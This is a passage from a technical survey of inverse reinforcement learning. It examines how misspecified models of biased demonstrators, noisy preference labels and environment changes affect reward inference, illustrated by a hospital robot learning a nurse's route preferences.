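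*Bounded suboptimality* means that the analyst knows only the most the demonstrator can lose by not acting optimally. Suppose a nurse with w_t = 0.4 always takes route B, although route A would be better by 0.2. A learner that assumes she is optimal infers that w_t is at most 0.375, which excludes her true weight. If the learner assumes only that she is within 0.5 of optimal, then route A's advantage, 8w_t − 3, can be at most 0.5, so w_t can be as high as 0.4375, a wider range that includes her true weight.

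*Systematic bias* shifts the demonstrator's choices in the same direction every time. Suppose route A now disturbs only one patient, but a nurse with w_t = 0.3 still believes it disturbs three. She calculates a penalty of 3.3 for A and 2.7 for B, so she takes B. The true penalty for A is 1.9. A learner that is given the true number of patients and assumes the nurse is optimal infers that 9w_t ≤ 4w_t + (1 − w_t), so w_t is at most 1/6. The robot then takes B and incurs a penalty 0.8 higher than A's on every trip, however many demonstrations it receives.

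*Corrupted labels* are comparisons or scores that, because of a misclick, carelessness or malice, don't record what the rater would prefer on reflection. These errors can be random or systematic.

### The same behaviour from different values

A nurse with a weight of 0.3 and a false belief takes route B every time, as does a nurse with a weight of 0.1 and a correct belief. The robot should take route A for the first nurse and route B for the second, but the two nurses behave identically.

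Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner produces π from R. To prove this, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

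Three explanations of a nurse who takes route B show how little the behaviour rules out:

- She wants nothing in particular and takes B out of habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants.

Watching the demonstrator in more wards would not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does there. The theorem holds even if the learner knows her policy perfectly.

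Without any assumption about the planner, a robot cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if each of two actions can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2. Choosing between them by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

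Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that specifies a planner and a reward needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy also needs only a short addition to produce any of the three explanations above, so they are among the simplest. An explanation that matches people's own view of their biases must also specify which actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few characters to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes any reward from its opposite.

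These results are partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible.

A follow-up, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this to two physical theories that make the same predictions. No data will change the theories' relative probability, and the choice between them doesn't affect predictions. But the choice between preferences matters for a robot that acts on the ones it infers, as the example of the two nurses shows.

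### Supplying the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that it cannot get from observation. They think such assumptions can be found. People often agree when they judge one another to be irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Much of the work on biased demonstrators makes an assumption of this kind. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reviews several attempts. Reddy and colleagues assumed that people act well given false beliefs about the dynamics, and learning those beliefs made the inferred reward more accurate. This assumption is right for the nurse who overestimates the disturbance on route A. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can do better than it would with an optimal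 demonstrator, because mistakes can reveal information about the reward. Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Another reply is that many apparent biases are a sensible use of limited time and brainpower, so a theory of efficient thinking could supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

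The hospital could ask the nurse how many patients she thinks route A disturbs. Her answer is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, but assuming that she answers honestly is much weaker than assuming that she never errs. The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, and every bound in the previous sections already makes some. The theorem does imply that demonstrations alone cannot confirm the behaviour model on which a bound depends, so it matters how badly the inference fails when that model is slightly wrong.

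### A small error in the behaviour model

Hong and colleagues study a learner that chooses the reward parameters θ to maximise the probability of the demonstrations under an assumed behaviour model. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the demonstrator's true action probabilities and the assumed ones.

Their first theorem shows that arbitrarily small departures from the demonstrator model can badly mislead the learner. For any task with continuous actions, any finite set of demonstrations and any tolerance, some demonstrator stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and under every reward, yet causes a squared error in θ greater than half the largest squared distance between any two parameters in the class.

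In an example from Hong and colleagues, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and θ determines which are best. The demonstrator follows the softmax rule unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the probability density in a tiny interval around one action is multiplied by about a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the demonstrator still almost never acts there, so the divergence from the learner's softmax model is negligible. But if the one recorded action falls in the interval, it is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and the learner misses it by treating the action as ordinary. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions that were recorded.

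Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity: as the parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least some positive constant m. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further cannot make vanilla popular again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. Where it holds for both the true and the assumed behaviour,

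expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/m) × D,

where D is the average divergence over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound is linear in D, but it limits the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires reducing D to a quarter.

The ward example shows how the constant m affects the bound. Suppose the nurse with the false belief follows the softmax rule with c = 1. She takes route B on 65% of trips, while a model with the correct number of patients predicts 31% at her true weight of 0.3. The learner fits a weight of 0.07, for a squared error of 0.05. Here D is 0.24, and if w_t can be anything from 0 to 1, m is also 0.24. The theorem then limits the squared error to 2, which is no help because two weights can't differ by more than 1. For a more reliable nurse with c = 5, m falls to about 10⁻⁸. The assumption is weakest where choices are nearly certain, because small changes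 in the weights then barely affect the probabilities.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for two specific biases. If the demonstrator uses a different discount factor from the one the learner assumes, D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where γ̃ is the assumed factor and γ* the demonstrator's. With two actions, rewards up to 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this is 3.6. A similar bound covers false beliefs about the dynamics. Both go to zero as the bias does, although they are loose.

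### Grids, landings and ten people

The experiments tested whether reward error stays small when the divergence is small. In three small grids, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer path past lava to a goal of unknown value. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the reward error grew with the divergence, and no small divergence produced a large error.

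The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

For the last test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a policy to imitate the players. They then gave the learner a series of behaviour models, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model came closer to the imitation policy.

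This is good evidence that ordinary biases do less damage than the adversarial one. But each task had only one unknown number, so there were few ways for different rewards to explain the same behaviour. Each model in the series was also closer to the correct one than the last, whereas a researcher improving a model of people doesn't know which changes will make it more accurate.

### Judging a reward by its order of policies

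Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Because a small ordinary distance between rewards can hide opposite preferences, they measure error by a STARC distance, which they compute in three steps:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
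2. Divide the result by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The first step removes differences that don't affect how policies compare, and the second removes the arbitrary scale. A distance of 0 means both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means the orders are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs. If one policy is at least as good as another under one reward, it can be worse under the other reward by at most the product of a constant, the distance, and the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

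Skalse and Abate then suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly under its assumed model. A model tolerates an error if this reward is always close to the true one. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. A wrong softmax parameter c (the "temperature") does no harm by this measure.

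Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), examines only whether the learned reward gives the right best policies or the right ordering of policies. The table combines the results for a learner that assumes the softmax rule, with unrestricted rewards.

| How the demonstrator differs from the model | Right best policies? | Right order of all policies? |
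|---|---|---|
| Different value of c | Yes | Yes |
| Another rule that takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Yes | Not in general |
| Different discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Different beliefs about the dynamics | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The second row covers many random slips. With unlimited data, the learner still finds the optimal policies from a demonstrator who acts optimally 80% of the time and randomly otherwise. The row does not cover the nurse with the false belief, because she takes the worse route most often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors.

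The tolerance for a wrong c covers the order of policies but not the size of losses. Suppose an analyst assumes c = 5 for the earlier nurse, whose true values are w_t = 1/2 and c = 1. With unlimited data, the analyst would infer a weight of 0.4. Both weights favour route A, but the loss from taking B is 1 under the true weight and 0.2 under the inferred one.

### Where the negative results come from

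The result about discounting follows from potential shaping. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9x to the reward for the first stage of route A and subtracting x from the reward for the second leaves the route's discounted value unchanged. The original and altered rewards therefore predict the same behaviour. But if the true factor is 0.89, the change adds 0.01x to the value of route A. With x = 100, route A gains 1, which is enough to cancel route B's advantage for a nurse with w_t = 1/4.

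Redistribution has the same effect for the dynamics. In the earlier example, a bed blocks route B half the time, and the first stage has an average reward of −2. Rewards of 98 when the corridor is clear and −102 when it is blocked have the same average. If the bed actually blocks the corridor 49% of the time, their average is 0, so an error of one percentage point changes the value of the route by 2.

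Both examples need rewards that are huge compared with the difference between the routes. If x cannot exceed 5, the same error in the discount factor changes the value of route A by at most 0.05, which would mislead only about a nurse who is nearly indifferent between the routes. This largely reconciles the two papers. Hong and colleagues assume a limit on the size of rewards, and their bound for discounting grows in proportion to that limit, whereas Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and use a distance that does not depend on size.

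When a nurse is nearly indifferent between routes, the STARC distance can be large even though little is at stake. With only two routes, normalisation preserves only which one is better. Weights of 0.37 and 0.38 favour different routes, so they are at the maximum distance of 1, although taking the wrong route would leave either nurse only 0.04 worse off.

A third result by Skalse and Abate depends on this directly. It covers any behaviour model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, which includes the softmax rule. No such model can guarantee a distance below 1 if the demonstrator's behaviour differs from it even slightly. When the reward is close to zero, the demonstrator acts almost at random, so reversing the reward hardly changes the behaviour. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this case alone is not too concerning, but they show that requiring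 every reward to have a fixed length doesn't remove the problem. A long reward can still leave a person nearly indifferent. For example, a reward that gives 100 for every trip and an extra 0.01 for route B barely affects the nurse's choice.

It helps to know a minimum for how strongly the demonstrator prefers one option to another. Suppose the hospital knows that one route is better for the nurse by at least 0.5. Under the softmax rule with c = 1, she takes route B on at least 62% of trips if it is the better route, and on at most 38% if it is the worse one. If the learner considers only weights that meet this condition, an error of up to 24 percentage points in the predicted frequency cannot make it prefer the wrong route.

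The definition of tolerance also considers the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. Skalse and Abate point out that an analyst with a prior over rewards can consider only a set of likely ones. If that set contains the true reward with probability 1 − δ, the learner searches within it, and the model tolerates the error there, then the learned reward is close to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

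It is mostly an open question which restrictions would be enough. The 2023 paper gives one class to which the discounting result does not apply, reward functions that reward only a single transition, since the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best. Restricting rewards to depend only on the present state and action rules out redistribution over next states, but it still allows shaping terms averaged over next states, and their values depend on the dynamics. Rewards with a few known features and bounded weights may avoid the problem if no combination of the features acts as shaping. The ward's two weights are an example, although a false belief about the dynamics still shifted the estimate from 0.3 to 1/6 or less. Every restriction also makes realizability harder to satisfy.

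### Options the demonstrator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a larger, cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

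The same can happen in the ward when the new corridor opens, offering a trip that takes 5 minutes and disturbs 1 patient. A nurse with w_t = 1/4 would prefer the corridor to route B, but nobody has told her about it, so she takes route B. The robot treats this as a rejection of the corridor and infers that 9w_t ≤ 5w_t + (1 − w_t), so w_t is at most 1/5, which excludes the true value of 1/4.

Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were wrong about which demonstrations a person could choose from, using random sets of demonstrations in four grids with lava. They compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved had it known the true options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so the robot often learned an equally good policy. The largest losses came when the robot's set included the best option but the person's didn't, and the person also had options the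 robot didn't know about. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot considers, and the robot infers the opposite of the true reward.

In a further test, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal. She could have avoided the lava completely only by stopping elsewhere, so she demonstrated a long path that crossed some of it. The robot learned a very inaccurate reward from this path and lost 0.67 compared with a robot that knew which paths she was considering.

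Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors cancel on average. The expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. The second condition fails in a hospital where the robot always knows more routes than the nurses do, so the result doesn't apply there.

### Declaring how far from optimal people are

If the demonstrator's errors have a known limit, the learner does not need a detailed model of them. Kim and colleagues use several imperfect demonstrators and declare, for each demonstrator k, the most it can fall short of optimal, ε_k. A reward remains feasible only if, under that reward, every demonstrator stays within its declared limit.

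These conditions are linear. Let d_k(s, a) be the share of demonstrator k's discounted time spent taking action a in state s. The average reward per step is then the sum of r(s, a) × d_k(s, a), written r·d_k. A reward r is feasible if there are values v(s) such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every s and a,

(1 − γ) × (average of v over starting states) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k.

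The first line makes v(s) at least the best return obtainable from s, and the second limits how far demonstrator k's return can be from that best return. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, so the declared levels must use the same scale.

Suppose two nurses in the original ward, where route A disturbs three patients, share the same values and are both within 0.5 of optimal. One takes B, which implies that w_t is at most 0.4375, and the other takes A, which implies that it is at least 0.3125. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and shrinks it exactly when that person's loss under some remaining reward would exceed their declared level. A third nurse who takes B with a declared level of 1 adds nothing, because no remaining weight gives B a loss above 0.5.

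Two theorems describe when the set shrinks towards rewards that explain optimal behaviour. In both, the error is the largest amount by which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under any reward still in the set.

The first theorem shows that this gap is at most ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε. Here d* describes how the optimal policy divides its time, d is any weighted average of the demonstrators' divisions of time, and ε is the average of their declared levels with the same weights. If d differs from d* in 5% of the time, the first term is 0.10, so with ε = 0.02 the gap is at most 0.12.

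The second theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. A reward is bad if the optimal policy falls short under it by more than δ. To exclude a bad reward, the data must include a demonstrator whose suboptimality is already within δ of the declared level under some reference reward that makes the optimal policy optimal. Moving from the reference reward to the bad one must also favour the optimal policy over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's suboptimality under the bad reward then exceeds the declared level. If the data include such a demonstrator for every bad reward, the gap is at most δ.

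Neither theorem bounds the robot's policy loss. The theorems concern how the optimal policy performs under the feasible rewards, whereas policy loss depends on how the robot's policy performs under the true reward. A constant reward makes the gap zero but gives the robot no guidance, so Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse.

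One test of the method used 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal, so all were far from optimal. The optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard likelihood method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often. In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The likelihood method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

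### A declared level that is too low

The theorems assume that the declared levels don't exclude the rewards the learner is trying to recover. The nurse with the false belief in the changed ward loses 0.8 on every trip. If the hospital declares a level of 0.5, the learner requires 6w_t − 1 ≤ 0.5, so it keeps only weights up to 0.25 and excludes her true weight of 0.3. Every remaining weight gives route B a loss of at most 0.5, so the hospital could certify that limit for a robot that copies her, although the actual loss is 0.8.

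The data may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a colleague with the same values knows the true number of patients and takes route A. With a declared level of zero, her choice implies that w_t is at least 1/6. Together, the two nurses' choices limit w_t to between 1/6 and 0.25, a range that looks informative but is wrong. An empty set would prove that at least one level is too low or that the nurses don't share a reward in the class, but it wouldn't show which.

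Setting the level too high is safer but makes the result less useful. A level of 0.8 only just includes the true weight, and a level of 5 would allow every weight. High levels also weaken the second recovery theorem, which requires demonstrators to be close to their declared limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild levels and gradually lowering them while monitoring performance on held-out data. This may find a useful reward but gives no guarantee, because nobody has established that the final levels are high enough. To get a guarantee, the hospital would have to measure the nurses' losses independently, for example by checking how many patients each route disturbs and what the nurses believe about it.

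### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. A new nurse might take route B for 20 nights, discover that A disturbs only one patient, and take A from then on. A learner that treats all her trips as optimal would infer that w_t is exactly 1/6, the only weight at which both routes are equally good. The later trips alone imply that w_t is at least 1/6, which is correct if her true w_t is 0.3.

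*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning which actions are best. The person sees the reward after each action, while the observer sees only the actions. In one version, the person is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice goes to zero over time. If the person's total shortfall after T steps is at most f(T) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always predicts that the person's last action was best has a total shortfall of at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T and 10,000 steps, this bound is 101, or about 0.01 per step.

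The observer is guaranteed to learn at most which action is best. Someone who takes the same action from the beginning could be indifferent between all actions or care only about that one. Whatever reward the observer predicts, it will be wrong by a constant amount per step in at least one of these cases. The observer therefore couldn't predict what the person would want if that action became unavailable.

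The other version assumes that the person follows the softmax rule with a known c, using an estimate of the reward that converges to the truth. She then takes every action sometimes, and the observer can estimate how much she values each one from the logarithms of the action frequencies. If the sum of the person's errors over T steps grows like √T, the sum of the observer's errors does too, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average error goes to zero. The bound holds with a stated probability over the randomness in the person's choices. It also contains the inverse of the smallest action probability, which is about 150 if one of two actions is better by 1 and c is 5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many states, giving less weight to states the person seldom visits.

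Neither version covers a person who stops learning too early. The nurse with the false belief never tries route A, so she never finds out she is wrong, and her total shortfall grows by 0.8 with every trip.

### Wrong and conflicting labels

In comparisons, a label is wrong if it names the response that the rater would not have preferred on reflection. Suppose a share ε of labels are flipped at random. If an accurate rater prefers x to y with probability p, the recorded probability is

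q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

As long as ε is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is, so enough labels for the same pair will identify the better response. But the flips distort the size of the gap in reward. With ε = 0.16, a Bradley–Terry model that ignores them estimates a true gap of 3 as 1.44 and a gap of 1.2 as 0.77. Since large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, the learned reward can misrank policies. Suppose one policy gains 3 over a baseline on half of its prompts and nothing on the rest, while another gains 1.2 on every prompt. The first has the higher average gain, 1.5 against 1.2, but the learned reward estimates the averages as 0.72 and 0.77 and so ranks the first policy lower. More data with the same error rate would not correct the ranking.

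An analyst who knows ε can remove the distortion by solving the equation for p. But this multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the same precision requires about 2.2 times as many labels when ε is 0.16, and 25 times as many when it is 0.4.

When the errors can follow any pattern, a bound must include a term that doesn't shrink as the data grows. If at most 10% of the labels for a pair are wrong and 60% of them favour x, the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A limit on the errors across all labels guarantees even less, because if 5% of all labels are wrong, they could all concern the same kind of prompt and completely reverse the preference there.

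Rates of agreement between raters don't show which case applies. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and their errors are independent and equally frequent, each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. But they might instead have different tastes and make no errors. And if they share a bias, they can agree on everything and both be wrong.

Shared bias is the dangerous kind of error for the prediction-powered bounds described earlier, because it may not average to zero and may differ between the policies being compared. For example, two models might each answer 70% of questions correctly. On the rest, the first responds "I don't know", while the second gives confident wrong answers, half of which raters mistake for correct ones. The raters then approve 70% of the first model's answers and 85% of the second's, so the second model looks better.

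An audit can bound this bias if someone can establish the right answers. Suppose an auditor checks 150 randomly chosen labels on a policy's outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of all labels that are wrong is at most the share found wrong plus 0.1, with 95% confidence. If 5% of the checked labels are wrong, the bound is 15%. The company in the earlier example had a lower bound of 0.645 on its model's average human score. If the scores are yes-or-no, subtracting 0.15 lowers that bound to about 0.50. The corrected bound holds with at least 90% confidence, because it relies on two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence. A larger audit would reduce the correction.

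No audit can resolve a disagreement about values. If 60% of raters always prefer concise answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones, every label is accurate. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these labels would treat the 40% as noise and favour concise answers by 0.41, a much weaker preference than any rater has. A policy that maximises this reward would give everyone concise answers. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine people's values. Until someone decides this, "policy loss under the true reward" has no definite meaning for the group.

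## When the environment changes after learning

Suppose that the nurse makes no mistakes and the robot's model includes everything she cares about. In the original ward, where route A disturbs three patients, she always takes route B, so her weight on time, w_t, is at most 3/8. The hospital then moves the robot to a new building, where route A still takes 4 minutes but disturbs only one patient. Route A's cost is now 1 + 3w_t, so it is better than route B if w_t is above 1/6 and worse if w_t is below 1/6.

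Her demonstrations are compatible with both. A learner that returns a single reward might report a weight of 0.1 or of 0.25. Both explain every trip she made, but they favour different routes in the new building, and a single number gives no indication of what the robot stands to lose. The whole range of possible weights does:

- If the robot takes B, its policy loss is 6w_t − 1 when w_t exceeds 1/6, which is at most 1.25.
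- If it takes A, its policy loss is 1 − 6w_t when w_t is below 1/6, which is at most 1.

So the hospital can still guarantee a loss of at most 1 by choosing route A, or an expected loss of at most 0.56 by choosing A with probability 5/9 and B otherwise. Copying the nurse, which was safe in the original ward, now has the weakest guarantee of the three. The demonstrations only lower the limit for route B, from 5 to 1.25. The limit of 1 for route A would hold without them, because it comes from a weight of 0, which they never excluded.

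### What one environment leaves open

If the nurse follows the softmax rule, how often she chooses each route also shows how much better one route is. If the analyst knows c, the scale of the reward is no longer arbitrary, so we can drop the rule that the two weights sum to 1. Suppose c is 1 and she takes B on 73% of trips in the original ward. The reward for B is then higher by 1, so 3w_d − 5w_t = 1, and many pairs of weights satisfy this equation.

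| w_t | w_d | Advantage of B, original ward | Advantage of B, new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The two rows remain indistinguishable however many trips she makes in the original ward. Her choices in the new building reveal the value of w_d − 5w_t, which gives a second equation and so determines both weights.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study the same problem for rewards that can take any value for each state and action. They assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator, who maximises expected reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which gives the softmax rule for a single choice. With unlimited data, one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping. The shaping terms, averaged over next states, depend on the dynamics,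 so a term that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment can change it in another. These terms form an S-dimensional subspace, where S is the number of states.

If the same person also demonstrates in a second environment, the rewards that fit both sets of demonstrations differ from the true one only by a term that counts as shaping in both environments. Each environment's shaping terms form a subspace. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so together they span at most 2S − 1 dimensions. When they span exactly 2S − 1, they share only the constants. Rolland and colleagues published this "rank condition" in 2022. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends, so under this condition the learned reward transfers everywhere.

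The rank condition either holds or fails, and with finite data it can mislead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-state example in which the demonstrator receives a reward of 1 per step in one state and nothing in the other. In the first environment, her actions don't affect where she goes, so she acts at random. In the second, one action in one state has an effect of size β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but if β is small, the reverse of the true reward explains her behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect, a robot that optimises the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted reward, which can be at most 10.

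The ward would have this problem if route A in the second building disturbed 2.99 patients on average. The two advantages would then differ by 0.01w_d, so an error of 0.05 in each could cause an error of 10 in w_d. When route A disturbs one patient, the advantages differ by 2w_d and the error in w_d is at most 0.05.

### How different is different enough?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because they share the constants. The second, θ, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. If a learned reward makes both demonstrators optimal to within ε̂, a robot that optimises it under any dynamics has a loss of at most

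ε̂ / (K sin²(θ/2)),

where K depends on the task and on how randomly the demonstrator acts. An angle of 10 degrees makes this limit 66 times as large as an angle of 90 degrees does. Reaching a given ε̂ with two demonstrators takes on the order of 1/ε̂² demonstrations from each.

The constants in the limit are discouragingly large. With the usual entropy bonus, the limit contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the bonus's weight. For R = 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, this factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that their conditions are sufficient in the worst case and may not be necessary. In their simulated grids, two demonstrators faced wind from different directions. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned reward transferred better, as the theorem predicts.

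Another proven bound applies to a single demonstrator. It has a term proportional to the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. More demonstrations don't shrink this term, but it is small if the dynamics have changed little.

Both results require a demonstrator who takes every action sometimes. Without such a demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult unless the analyst restricts the rewards. If an optimal nurse takes route B in the original ward and route A in the new building, we can infer only that w_t is between 1/6 and 3/8, however many trips she makes. That range is enough to choose between the routes in either building, but not between route B and the corridor that takes 5 minutes and disturbs 1 patient, because the corridor is better only if w_t exceeds 1/5. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning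 Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* proves a transfer guarantee for optimal demonstrators, but only when the target environment resembles the source by two measures modelled on coverage. Like the paper's other guarantees, this one doesn't determine which reward is the nurse's.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are expensive, so it matters which environments they come from. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner has a finite list of environments with known dynamics. In each of n rounds, it picks one and receives m demonstrations from an entropy-regularised demonstrator whose c it knows. The reward is a weighted sum θ·φ of known features.

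For each environment, an information matrix measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to a change in θ in any direction. In the ward, it is

c × p(1 − p) × xxᵀ,

where p is the share of trips on which she takes B, and x lists the differences between the routes in minutes and patients. These are (5, −3) in the original ward and (5, −1) in the new building. Changing θ at right angles to x doesn't affect her choices, so her demonstrations contain no evidence about that direction. Let H be the sum of the matrices over all rounds so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the ellipsoid

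(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ) ≤ 40 d ln(3cdnm/δ) / m,

where d is an effective number of dimensions. Its shape reflects the evidence in each direction, like that of the ellipsoid for comparisons.

The ellipsoid is valid only once H is large enough in every direction that at least one listed environment reveals. The learner therefore warms up by visiting the environments in turn. After that, it picks the environment with the largest information gain. An environment's gain is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the information it provides to the information already in H. For the two buildings, the gain is one divided by the number of trips already watched there. After 90 trips in the original ward and 10 in the new building, the gains are 1/90 and 1/10, so the learner watches the new building next.

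Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in each listed environment is at most its gain multiplied by the right-hand side of the ellipsoid formula. Suppose the list has ten buildings, nine of them with the same routes as the original ward. Over 100 trips, taking turns gives the tenth building only 10 trips, so its gain is 1/10. Choosing by gain gives it about 50 trips, which lowers its gain to about 1/50.

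This is why the final rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. If the warm-up uses at most half the rounds and m isn't too large, the loss in the worst listed environment is of order

d × (number of revealed directions) / (nm),

up to logarithms. As in Wu and colleagues' result, this fast rate applies to a regularised objective, here one that rewards randomness, and not to the policy loss. With the exact weights of 1/4 and 3/4, a robot that follows the softmax rule with c = 1 in the new building still takes the worse route on 38% of trips and has an expected policy loss of 0.19.

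For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term of order g × B², where B is an upper limit on the length of θ. The factor g is the most information that the new environment contains about any direction no listed environment reveals. If the hospital can demonstrate only in the original ward, the direction (3, 5) stays unknown. That direction matters in the new building, so more demonstrations in the original ward cannot reduce the second term. The full statement also multiplies the bound by a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards and the square of the horizon, unless the list covers every direction that matters.

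The bound has a further term for a demonstrator who isn't optimal for the true reward. Villin and colleagues assume that she optimises a slightly different reward, which is the same in every environment. The term is a constant multiple of her own largest loss, and more data doesn't remove it. The assumption allows for an analyst who has c slightly wrong, since that only rescales θ, but not for a nurse who believes that route A still disturbs three patients in the new building. The only weights that explain her trips in both buildings have w_d = 0 and a negative w_t, which would mean that she doesn't mind disturbing patients and prefers longer trips.

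### Random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. The ten environments in each list either differed from one another to a similar degree or differed unevenly, with some nearly redundant and others isolated. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives this loss averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

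| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Choosing by gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments mattered most when they all differed to a similar degree. The choice among them had its largest effect when some differed more than others. With ten equivalent environments, all the methods performed about equally well. Learning a reward in one environment did worse than copying the behaviour.

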